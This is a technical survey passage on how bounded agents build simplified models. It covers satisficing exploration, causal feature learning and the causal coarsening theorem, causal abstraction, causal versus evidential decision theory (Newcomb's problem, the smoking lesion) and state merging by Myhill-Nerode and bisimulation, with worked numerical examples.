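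Suppose a robot has four lifts to choose from. One gives a reward of 10 and the others give 9, and each is equally likely to be the best. Finding the best lift takes 2 bits, giving that target a loss of 2. Always using the first lift takes no bits and has an expected squared shortfall of 0.75. With β = 1, its loss is 0.75, so the robot should use the first lift rather than search for the best one. If the other three lifts gave 5, the expected squared shortfall would be 18.75 and the search would be worthwhile.

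Arumugam and Van Roy tested the method on problems with up to 250 independent options. The agent behaved almost at random when β was very small and like standard Thompson sampling when β was very large. Some intermediate values led it quickly to good but imperfect options, and others led it to the best option sooner than Thompson sampling did. The tests covered only choices with immediate consequences.

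*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to neural networks and to tasks with delayed consequences. The agent keeps a distribution over the optimal action values and calculates a separate target action for each state it reaches. In small grid worlds, changing β produced behaviour that ranged from adequate to optimal. The method needs more computation at each step than its standard counterpart, and the designer has to tune β for each problem.

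A more recent proposal, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), replaces the single target with a sequence of increasingly complex ones. Each target covers a finite part of the environment, and the agent chooses which one to pursue at each step. This is meant to keep the agent acquiring reward-relevant information at a steady rate instead of stopping once it reaches an acceptable compromise.

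An agent with fixed memory must eventually discard old evidence to make room for new. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves to another country and should forget details specific to its old home. Their regret bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that the target is fixed and that the agent never becomes less certain about it.

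## Telling causes from indicators

An influence diagram starts from named features, such as a lamp and a lift. A robot with a camera starts from pixels and has to build features from them before it can work out which are causes. It can group images by what seeing them predicts or by what would happen if someone changed them, and the two groupings can differ. The colours of the lamp beside the lift form two classes when grouped by what they predict, but only one when grouped by what changing them would do, because painting the lamp doesn't affect the lift.

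### Two partitions of the same images

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) studies how images influence a behaviour, such as the firing of a neuron. In its main example, a hidden cause H₁ puts a vertical bar in the image whenever it is on, and a second hidden cause does the same with a horizontal bar. Each cause is on half the time, independently of the other. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on H₁, so the horizontal bar is a cause of the behaviour. The vertical bar is only an indicator, because it shows that H₁ is on but does not itself affect the behaviour.

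Two images i and j belong to the same class of the observational partition if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). They belong to the same class of the causal partition if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), where man(I = i) means replacing the image with i and leaving the hidden causes alone. If h stands for the state of the hidden causes, the two probabilities are:

P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

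P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h)

Only the weights differ. An image that the agent finds is evidence about the hidden causes, but an image that it inserts is not.

Some invented numbers make this concrete.

| Image | State of H₁ when the image occurs naturally | Chance of T when the image is seen | Chance of T when the image is inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | off | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Vertical bar only | on | 0.5 | 0.30 |
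| Horizontal bar only | off | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | on | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Inserting any image with a horizontal bar gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, because H₁ is on half the time whatever the agent inserts. Inserting an image without one gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the four observational classes reduce to two causal classes.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent that only wants to change the behaviour can ignore vertical bars. Suppose it looks at the image before deciding whether to add a horizontal bar. If the image is blank, H₁ is off, and the bar raises the chance of T from 0.1 to 0.6. If the image has a vertical bar, H₁ is on, and the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Let T be worth 1 and adding a bar cost 0.45. An agent that ignores vertical bars breaks even on average by adding the horizontal one. An agent that adds it only to blank images gains 0.05 each time.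 The causal partition is enough for an agent that inserts images blindly, but one that looks first may need the observational partition too. (This assumes that the agent's decision is not itself evidence about H₁.)

Chalupka and colleagues define a "spurious correlate" as a variable that separates the observational classes within each causal class. In this example, it is the vertical bar. They prove that the causal class and the spurious correlate together contain all the information in the image that helps predict T. But the causal class can also contain non-causal evidence. Suppose the two hidden causes tend to be on together, so that H₁ is on in 80 per cent of the images with a horizontal bar. Seeing a horizontal bar then gives T a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84, while inserting one still gives 0.75. The horizontal bar is now both a cause and an indicator, and no regrouping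 of images can separate the two roles.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Merging the first two observational classes in the table gives one causal class, and merging the last two gives the other. Under the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, as it is here. An agent that has sorted images by what they predict may have to merge some classes to find the causal ones, but it should not have to split any.

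In the proof, a violation would require two images with different effects to give exactly the same observed probability of T. This requirement is a polynomial equation in the probabilities that define the system. Unless such an equation holds everywhere, its solutions have zero volume in the space of all possible values of those probabilities, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

There are exceptions. If the 0.6 in the table were 0.5, images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical bar would both predict T with probability 0.5, so they would share an observational class. Inserting a horizontal bar would make the probability of T 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, while inserting a vertical bar alone would still make it 0.30. The shared class would contain images with two different effects, so neither partition would be a coarsening of the other.

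There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, so an agent cannot test them all. To reduce the number of experiments, Chalupka and colleagues propose that the agent first group images by observed probability. It then picks one image from each group, inserts it repeatedly, measures how often T follows, and gives every image in the group the same causal label. With the original numbers, four experiments are enough, and the agent then merges the groups with equal results. With the altered numbers, it would run three experiments and mislabel part of the middle group, whichever image it picked from that group.

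A network that labels familiar images correctly may still mislabel new ones. In a simulation with bar images, Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network on the labels and used it to alter images in ways meant to switch the behaviour on or off. They tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. Almost 40 per cent of the alterations failed at first. After twenty rounds about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned to change the horizontal bar and leave the vertical one alone.

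### What "almost all" assumes

Zero volume implies zero probability only if the probability distribution over the settings is suitably smooth. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, acknowledge that results of this kind matter only to someone who accepts that assumption. A designer who made two warning signals equally persuasive would produce the tie that the theorem treats as negligible. Evolution or a control system might also produce such a tie.

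Near ties are a problem even when exact ties never occur. If the horizontal bar alone gave 0.51 instead of 0.6, the theorem would hold, but the agent would need about 20,000 observations of each kind of image before the difference from 0.50 reached two standard errors. For 0.6, it needs about 200. With less data, it would group the two kinds together and make the same mistake as with an exact tie.

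The 2014 paper states the theorem for almost all systems that produce a given observational partition, which is wrong if taken literally. Once we require images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical bar to share a class, almost every choice of the remaining probabilities gives them different effects. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, give a later version that instead fixes which images have the same effect and which images are equally likely under every state of the hidden cause. Images that differ only in the height of a bar are alike in both respects, so they share an observed probability. By the theorem, other matches in observed probability are rare.

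Without such similarities, every image would have its own observed probability, and grouping images would save no experiments. Like other exact criteria, the causal partition may merge no images, so Huang and colleagues suggest approximate partitions. They also extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcomes into intervals. The designer has to choose the intervals, and the agent can't recover differences within an interval.

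A further result, from *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016), gives a reason not to rely too heavily on "almost all". The paper drops the assumption that someone has already defined the effect, and sorts causes and effects together. In its simulation, a horizontal bar makes a group of neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a rhythm with probability 0.8. The images fall into four causal classes, but someone who cares only about the pulse needs just two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. The example can be simplified this way because two separate mechanisms produce the two effects, although the paper notes that almost all systems allow no such simplification. Systems built from separate parts have zero volume in the space of all systems, but scientists and engineers want to model them most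 often.

### Merging according to the agent's interests

The causal partition depends only on probabilities. Kinney and Watson object that it therefore separates options whose difference hardly matters to the agent, and merges outcomes whose difference matters a great deal. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. Each cell below gives the probability of dying at that age if the person takes the option, with the utility in brackets.

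| Option | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772.00 |
| Other brands | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729.32 |
| No smoking | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947.05 |

The causal partition separates the two kinds of cigarette because 0.026 differs from 0.024. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, because each option makes these two outcomes equally likely.

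The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because merging the two outcomes cannot affect this choice. For a Marlboro smoker, the merged outcome has probability 0.052 and an average utility of 600, so it contributes 31.2 to the total, the same as the two separate outcomes combined. The merger also leaves the totals for the other options unchanged. It would do harm if a new option, such as a treatment that prevents early deaths, changed the relative probabilities of the two outcomes.

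Kinney and Watson propose merging outcomes only if they have the same utility under every option, and dividing options into two classes by whether they achieve the highest expected utility. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, 1,947.05, so it is alone in one class, and all cigarettes go into the other. Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the coarsening theorem for this partition of options, so an agent can again group options by observation before it experiments.

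Kinney and Watson also applied their method to 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature records from the Pacific, in which the original method had found four wind patterns. When they assumed an agent that strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26 °C, only one pattern stood out, a strong westerly wind associated with El Niño. They argue that discovery always serves goals, in reply to the possible objection that such a method reflects the agent's interests rather than the structure of the climate.

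The method puts every inferior option in one class, however much the options differ. Suppose the person cannot stop smoking. Marlboro is now the best option by 42.68, but the model no longer distinguishes it from the other brands. A fourth option that meant certain death before age 50 would be in the same class too. The loosest criterion for merging states has the same weakness. Merging only options whose expected utilities lie within a fixed tolerance of one another would be safer. A tolerance of 50 still merges the cigarette brands, and it limits the loss to 50 whichever options become unavailable, as long as the probabilities and utilities stay the same.

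*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an agent's goal, such as keeping an electric taxi from running out of battery. The taxi problem has about 8,200 states on a 10 × 10 grid. The method looks for minimal sets of conditions that are enough to put a state in a chosen group, such as the states where a flat battery is likely. A low battery and a long way to the charging station might be enough, whatever the passenger is doing. The method then puts states that satisfy the same sets of conditions into one class. On several standard problems, this gave small models with nearly optimal policies. But the method has to analyse the full model first, so it helps mainly when conditions found on a small version of a problem carry over to a large one, which they often did.

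### Abstractions that lose causal detail

Merging the values of one variable affects the rest of the causal model. Causal abstraction is the relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that the field has several competing definitions and no agreed formalism, but they identify a common requirement that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model.

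This fails when a class contains values with different effects. In the neuron example, inserting an image with a vertical bar has no definite effect on the pulse, because the pulse has probability 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and zero if it doesn't. Total cholesterol has the same problem, since one of its components lowers the risk of heart disease and the other raises it. Most definitions of causal abstraction exclude such cases, but a bounded agent can't always avoid them.

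Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, show how to keep the coarse model consistent anyway. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so the probability of approval after buying a cheap plan could be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the plan.

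They interpret the intervention as a mixture of the cheap plans, in the proportions that each company normally sells them. Four fifths of the first company's cheap plans are plan 1, so a cheap plan there leads to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite mix, which gives 0.26. If customers are equally likely to use either company, the overall effect of a cheap plan is 0.50. (The paper prints 0.596, because at that point it weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3, although its model makes them equally likely.)

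In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so anyone who knows the plan can ignore the company. In the coarse model, the company matters even when the price is known, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The coarse graph therefore needs a new arrow from company to approval. An agent that stops distinguishing between the cheap plans has to distinguish between the companies. If it dropped both distinctions because the detailed model did not need the company, it would get the wrong answer for each company.

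Xia and Bareinboim turn this into general rules. When a variable loses causally relevant detail, the coarse graph adds arrows from its direct causes to its effects. If the variable has two effects, the graph must also treat them as sharing a hidden cause, because both depend on the lost detail. They prove that the extended graph captures exactly the constraints that the coarse variables obey. A causal question about these variables can be answered from the available data if and only if standard methods can answer it on that graph.

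The answers are only as accurate as the mixture of plans they assume. A customer who can see all three plans would pick plan 1 and get 0.9 from either company, so 0.74 applies to someone who takes whichever cheap plan the company sells. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, usually give all the detailed interventions equal weight before computing the mixture in each class. That would make the effect of a cheap plan 0.50 at both companies. Neither convention is correct in general, so a designer should choose the one that matches how the agent's coarse commands turn into detailed actions.

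Simoes and colleagues also show that compression can miss causal distinctions when it ignores causes. Their method searches for the shortest summary of some variables that preserves a chosen amount of control over an outcome. If only control matters and the summary has exactly as many values as there are causal classes, the best summary is the causal partition. One test simulated four mutations in mice and their effect on body mass, with the strain of mouse influencing both the mutations and body mass. The 16 combinations of mutations have only four distinct effects. The third mutation matters only when the first two are both present, and the fourth never matters. The method found these four classes in 95 per cent of runs, given only observational data and the instruction to adjust for strain. The standard version, which preserves whatever predicts body mass, failed to find them.

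An agent that merges actions with different effects can at least bound its loss. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) gives a bound for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Abstraction shifts an action's expected reward by at most the sum of two errors, one in the predicted effects of interventions and one in the rewards. An agent that picks an action that looks best in the coarse model therefore loses at most twice that sum. Suppose an insurance customer can afford only the two cheap plans, and the model values both at 0.50. If plan 1 is actually worth 0.9 and plan 2 is worth 0.1, each estimate is off by 0.4 and the bound is 0.8. A customer who gets plan 2 instead of plan 1 loses that full amount.

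Such a bound holds for the conditions under which the errors were measured. If the first company began to sell mostly plan 2, the figure of 0.74 would be wrong even though no plan had changed. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) addresses this by combining errors over a set of environments as well as a set of interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, the bound on the error of coarse models that a program learns for itself falls in proportion to the quantity that training minimises.

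## When the agent's own choice is evidence

An agent's own choice can be an indicator, like the lamp beside the lift. If an inherited condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, someone who lights a cigarette gets evidence that they are at higher risk of cancer, even if smoking itself does no harm. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should count such evidence when it chooses, and therefore about whether a model used for choosing must keep it. Their disagreement is easier to follow after considering the simpler problem of how to pick the states of the world.

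### How the choice of states can mislead

Passing an exam adds 10 to a student's utility, and studying for it subtracts 2. The chance of passing is 0.9 if the student studies and 0.2 otherwise. The student models the decision with two states, "pass" and "fail".

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Studying is the better choice because it raises the probability of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. Studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Not studying is better by 2 in each column, but comparing the options column by column ignores the effect of studying on the probability of passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out this error with a similar example.

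Every number in the table is right, but the student wrongly holds the exam result fixed while comparing the rows. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz requires the states in such a table to be independent of the acts.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage built this requirement into his theory by giving each state a single probability, whichever act the agent chooses. He called the whole world the grand world and accepted that nobody can list all its states. People instead decide in small worlds, where each state is a set of grand-world states, as in the omelette example. An outcome such as "pass" is therefore a gamble, because its value depends on details that the small world leaves out. Savage could not give general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

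The table needs to distinguish a student who would pass anyway from one who would pass only by studying. Splitting "pass" into five grades would add detail but not help, because not studying would still be better by 2 in every column.

### Two ways to repair the table

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) keeps the states and changes the probabilities. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) V(S & A)

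where the sum runs over all states S. This gives the correct values of 7 and 2. It also gives the same answer however finely the agent divides the states, because V(S & A) is itself a weighted average over the parts of S. Suppose passing is worth 12 with a distinction and 8 without, and half of those who study and pass get a distinction. Studying is then worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2), which is still 7.

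Jeffrey's theory is an evidential decision theory because it uses P(S | A), which measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state. Causal decision theories count only the act's influence on the state.

David Lewis's version, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), changes the states instead. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent cannot affect which hypothesis is true, so each hypothesis K has one fixed probability:

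U(A) = Σ P(K) V(K & A)

If nobody would fail because of studying, the student has three hypotheses to consider.

| | Pass either way | Pass only with study | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying is again worth 7 and not studying 2, and neither row is better in every column. But the formula depends on using the right states. Lewis noted that if each state consists of worlds the agent values equally, every act gets the same expected value, because the same probabilities multiply the same payoffs.

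Brian Skyrms (1980) separates the factors an agent cannot influence, K, from those it may influence, C:

U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K & A) V(C & K & A)

Suppose the exam paper is equally likely to be easy or hard. With study, the chance of passing is 1 on an easy paper and 0.8 on a hard one. Without study, it is 0.3 on an easy paper and 0.1 on a hard one. Studying is worth 8 if the paper is easy and 6 if it is hard, for an average of 7. Not studying is worth 3 if the paper is easy and 1 if it is hard, for an average of 2.

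A bounded agent cannot handle every complete dependency hypothesis. With ten possible acts and five possible outcomes, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways for the outcome to depend on the act. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) takes up James Joyce's objection that Lewis's formulation does not work for small-world decisions. But an agent that maximises expected value can merge most dependency hypotheses, because it needs only the chance of each outcome under each act, which is at most 50 numbers. The student needs only the chance of passing with studying, 0.9, and without it, 0.2. If 2 per cent of students would pass only without studying and 8 per cent would fail either way, those chances would be the same, so the two expected values would still be 7 and 2.

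### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

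| Prediction | Payoff for the opaque box alone | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Jeffrey's formula gives:

- one box: 1,000,000q
- two boxes: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when q is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than a coin toss. With q = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

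The choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p that the million is there for both options. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

The choice of states can also determine which act Savage's formula recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent uses the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with fixed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Taking one box then has the higher expected utility. If the states are instead "predicted one box" and "predicted two boxes", taking both boxes does. A causal theorist rejects the first pair of states because, once the predictor has made its prediction, the agent's choice determines whether that prediction is right.

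The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both, since everyone who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind. The two sides make different comparisons, one between people who choose differently and the other between the options open to one person. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim that one theory performs better without defining good performance.

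Before the prediction, the agent's disposition can influence what the predictor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal theorist can therefore recommend developing a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is irrational once the boxes are filled. Whichever theory it follows, an agent that might meet such a predictor needs a model that links its disposition to the prediction.

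Lewis and others observed that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike has the same structure. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but each one's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A causal agent defects at any probability that both choose alike, while an evidential agent cooperates if that probability is above 5/7.

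### The smoking lesion

In the smoking-lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. In the usual version, smoking does not cause cancer. Sjölander treats the problem as a standard case of confounding, where a common cause makes two things occur together.

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of the rest, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 100. Cancer then affects 42 per cent of smokers, 18 per cent of non-smokers and 30 per cent of people overall.

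| | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory, using only these figures | 10 − 42 = −32 | −18 | don't smoke |
| Causal theory | 10 − 30 = −20 | −30 | smoke |

Far fewer people defend the evidential answer here than in Newcomb's problem. Giving up cigarettes would deprive the agent of a pleasure without making the lesion any less likely.

Ellery Eells defended evidential theory by arguing that the agent in the smoking case has more evidence than the objection assumes. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, an agent who notices whether it has the craving already knows everything its choice could reveal about the lesion. In d-separation terms, conditioning on the craving blocks the path between the choice and the lesion. The chance of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, so evidential theory also recommends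 smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Eells also applied it to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of its choice and the prediction, and concluded that an evidential agent would take both boxes.

The defence replaces one distinction with another, since the agent can ignore the evidence its choice provides only if it tracks its own cravings, beliefs and desires. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know them but not how they produce its choice. Simon Huttegger, who developed a later version of the defence, accepts that the two theories can still disagree if a predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A bounded agent with a poor model of itself could easily face such a predictor.

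Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", in which agents choose the act with the highest expected payoff for themselves, instead of the one with the highest average payoff across the population. In the example above, someone who dislikes smoking should abstain, even though smoking is better on average. To compare theories, Sjölander imagines imposing each one on a whole population, for instance through education, and measuring the average payoff. Personal decision theory is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. With the invented figures, making everyone smoke gives an average of −20 and making everyone abstain gives −30, so the causal answer does better. An evidential theorist could object that a test based on interventions favours the causal side from the start.

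### A bet on the past

Evidential theorists have their own counterexamples. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010) describes a choice that Billy offers Suzie. She can take Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it. Both bets are on the proposition P that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would now lower her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
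|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She also believes that her choice is free in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends Bet 2.

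Causal theory recommends Bet 1. Nothing Suzie does now can affect the distant past, so P has the same probability p whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, so Bet 1 is better by $9. Ahmed concludes that causal theory recommends a certain loss over a certain win.

The underlying question is how to suppose an act. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) distinguishes two ways. An agent can reason as if it had just learned that the act took place and revise its beliefs about what led up to it, or it can hold fixed what came before the act. Causal theorists usually do the latter. On Lewis's account of what would happen if Suzie acted differently, the past stays as it was until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" breaks the actual laws just enough to change what she does.

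A causal theorist can accept the advice. If Suzie takes Bet 1 and loses $1, then P was false, and Bet 2 would have lost her $10. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes, but it is harder to accept here because Suzie knows in advance that she will lose.

Another reply is to ignore combinations of act and past that cannot occur. Under determinism, Suzie cannot raise her hand if P is true or lower it if P is false. Removing those two cells leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, all four cells remain possible, and the agent still takes both boxes. But if the predictor could not be wrong, the same rule would leave $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so the agent should take one. Causal theorists such as Howard Sobel disagree, holding that even a prediction that is certain to be accurate gives no reason to take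 one box.

### A bet on the laws

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* discusses a second case from Ahmed, in which the agent is nearly certain that a particular set of deterministic laws, L, is true. In a simple version, the agent can bet on L or against it, and a correct bet pays 1. Betting on L seems obviously right. But if L is true, the past and L together determine which bet the agent makes, so supposing the other bet while holding the past fixed means supposing that L is false.

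| What is actually the case | If the agent bet on L | If the agent bet against L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent bets on it | wins | wins |
| L is true and the agent bets against it | loses | loses |
| L is false | loses | wins |

In the first row, betting against L would have required a small miracle, which would have made L false and the bet correct. The two options do equally well in the first two rows, so only the last row matters. If the agent gives L a probability of 0.99, betting against it is better by 0.01, although the agent is 99 per cent sure that such a bet would lose.

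*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes this result to the standard account of "what would happen if", rather than to causal theory itself. It offers two repairs. The first lets the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but the act is different. The second rewrites the bet with rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every hypothetical situation. The bet is then about whether L holds in the actual world, so a miracle in an imagined world doesn't affect it. With either repair, the agent can give L a probability of 0.99 under both options and bet on it. Holding the laws fixed does not resolve the bet on the past, though, because Bet 1 is better by $9 whenever P has the same probability under both acts.

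Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that the difficulty affects not just Lewis's account but every theory that values an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Elga shows that no such theory can recommend both betting on the laws in a case like this one and taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Since the past and the laws together determine the act, an agent cannot consistently suppose a different act while holding both fixed. An agent that believes in determinism therefore has to decide which of the two its model lets vary.

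### Interventions as ordinary probabilities

Causal and evidential decision theory may also differ less than they seem to. Schwarz describes a suggestion by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that the two sides actually disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention. Causal theorists, unlike evidential theorists, treat the act as an intervention, and therefore as independent of its usual causes.

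*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) shows how to express an intervention without a special causal operator. In its example, the severity of a headache affects how much aspirin people take. The paper adds a second set of variables for a hypothetical world in which someone assigns the dose. It then specifies how the two worlds are related and writes a single joint distribution over both. The effect of assigning a dose is an ordinary probability in this larger model.

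For the smoking lesion, it is enough to add one variable that records whether a choice came about in the usual way or independently of the lesion. The chance of cancer given smoking is 0.42 for a usual choice and 0.30 for an independent one. Suppose the agent gives probability r to its choice being independent, and that half of all independent choosers smoke. Under Jeffrey's formula, the value of smoking is then −32 + 12r and the value of not smoking is −18 − 12r, so the agent should smoke if r is above about 0.58.

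The causal assumptions remain, but they are now part of the joint distribution. Someone has to specify that an independent choice leaves the lesion and its effect on cancer unchanged. Records of who smoked and who fell ill do not establish this, and an agent cannot determine from them what value of r to use for itself.

A forum post, *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, proposes that the agent condition on all the inputs to its act. An agent that knew whether it had the lesion would then see no connection between smoking and cancer. However, if the inputs fully determine the act, all other acts have probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula leaves the values of those acts undefined. Isaac Levi held that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts at all while deliberating. Joyce replied that it may, and that an agent that regards itself as free need not make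 those probabilities match its earlier evidence about what it will do.

Even a causal theorist has reason to keep the correlation between smoking and the lesion in the model. Suppose an agent has smoked, its choice came about in the usual way, and it must now decide whether to pay 10 for a scan that would reduce the loss from cancer from 100 to 70. The scan saves 30 if the agent gets cancer, so it is worth having if the chance of cancer is above one third. The chance for a smoker is 0.42, so the agent should have the scan. An agent that had deleted the correlation because it was irrelevant to the decision to smoke would use the population figure of 0.30 and wrongly decline.

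## Merging the states that need not be told apart

A designer who has searched for causes and evidence has a list of relevant features, but a model that keeps every combination of their values is usually larger than necessary. For example, the robot has to read the lamp before it chooses a route, but it can forget the lamp once it is upstairs. The designer must then find the coarsest partition of the states that can still be used to answer the questions the model was built for. For several kinds of question, exactly one such partition exists, and an algorithm can find it.

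### Pasts that no continuation separates

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the oldest result of this kind in 1957. It concerns automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and have a finite number of internal states. An example is a lock with two keys, 1 and 2, that is open whenever the last two presses were 1 and then 2. A continuation is any further series of presses, including none at all. It separates two pasts if adding it to each leaves the lock open in one case and closed in the other. Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a machine may merge two pasts exactly when no continuation separates them.

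The lock has three classes of pasts. If the last two presses were 1 and 2, the lock is already open, so the empty continuation separates these pasts from the others. For the other pasts, pressing 2 opens the lock if the last press was 1 and leaves it closed otherwise. No continuation separates the pasts any further, so three internal states are enough, however many keys people have pressed.

If a machine merged two pasts that some continuation separates, it would give the same answer for both after that continuation, and one of the answers would be wrong. A correct machine therefore needs at least one state per class. The classes themselves can serve as states, because the current class and the next symbol determine the next class. If a continuation separated two pasts after the same next symbol, that symbol followed by the continuation would separate the original pasts, so they could not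 have been in the same class. The smallest machine therefore has one state per class, and any other machine of that size differs only in the names of its states.

No finite machine can do a task that has infinitely many classes. For example, a lock that opens whenever people have pressed 1 and 2 equally often would have to store the exact difference between the two counts. The epsilon-transducer applies the same test to an agent's histories, with probabilities of observations in place of "open" and "closed".

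### Bisimulation

Bisimulation, the strictest of the five merging criteria, lets a designer who already has a list of states and their transition probabilities look just one step ahead instead of examining continuations of every length. One step is enough because bisimulation compares the probabilities of moving into whole classes of states. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a class only if R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every action a and every class C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C.

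The second condition refers to the classes the designer is trying to find, so the designer cannot check a pair of states in isolation. Many partitions satisfy the definition, including the useless one that gives every state its own class, but one is always the coarsest. This is because the designer can combine any two qualifying partitions into one at least as coarse as both, by linking any two states that either partition merges and putting all states joined by a chain of links into one class. Each new class is a union of old ones, so linked states still have equal chances of reaching it, and the new partition also qualifies.

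### Partition refinement

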